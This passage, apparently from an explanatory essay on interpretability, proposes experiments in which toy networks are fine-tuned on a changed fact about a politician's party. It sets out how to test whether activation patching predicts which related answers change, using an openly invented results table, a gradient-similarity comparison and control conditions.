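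Next, the researchers would fine-tune a fresh copy of each network on the news that Ms Smith has joined the other party, without mentioning any of the 12 derived facts about her. They would change her membership rather than the party's position because He and colleagues' networks were better at using new facts in the first step of an inference. Training would continue until every copy gave her new party with the same probability, so that differences in learning speed wouldn't affect the comparison. The researchers would then ask all the questions again, including those about other members, whose answers should stay the same. They would repeat this for many members, starting from the original weights each time.

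The table gives invented results for Ms Smith. It assumes that the answers in each shorter list also appear in the longer ones.

| | Network like Abe | Network like Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Answers predicted to change | 2 | 10 |
| Answers that changed | 3 | 9 |
| Correct predictions out of 12 | 11 | 11 |
| Correct if the predictions are swapped | 5 | 5 |

Swapping the predictions matters because some answers might be easy to change in any network. If each network's own predictions are much more accurate for it than the other network's predictions, the researchers have learned something specific to that network.

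They should also compare patching with a simpler method. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) measures whether two answers depend on similar weights. The method calculates how a small change in each weight would affect each answer's probability, then measures how closely the two patterns align. For the toy networks' outputs for the party and Ms Smith, the measure is 0 in the network like Abe and about 0.58 in the one like Bob. Huang and colleagues found some evidence for the same idea in larger models. With most editing methods, edits spread more to related facts when, by one measure, pre-training had tied the facts together more strongly in the weights, though this was only a correlation.

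This method nearly calculates what the first step of fine-tuning will do, so we would learn little about beliefs from its success. Patching would be stronger evidence if it predicted changes that this method missed, or if its predictions also held when the researchers changed Ms Smith's party by model editing.

Another control is to rewrite one of the networks without changing its outputs or how it reaches them, for example by enlarging the weights in one layer and shrinking those in the next. Fine-tuning the rewritten copy would show how much divergence can come from the scale of the weights alone.

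The clearest evidence against a difference in storage would be that both networks change the same answers for nearly every member, whichever method the researchers used to change the fact. If patching had predicted different changes, it would have been a poor guide to what the networks store. A hidden difference would be even less likely if the networks also matched on other kinds of news.

Divergence between the networks would be evidence of different storage only if swapped predictions were less accurate than unswapped ones and the two networks diverged more from each other than the rewritten copy did from its original.

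They would also need to rule out a difference in change policy. Both networks might store Ms Smith's position directly and also be able to derive it from her party, but differ in which source determines the answer when the two conflict. The researchers could block one route at a time in the original networks by replacing its activity with typical activity from other questions, rather than setting units to zero, which Yavuz found can mislead. If both networks still gave the right answer with either route blocked, both would have the direct belief and the means to derive it. A difference in policy would then explain their different responses to the news better than a difference in what they store.
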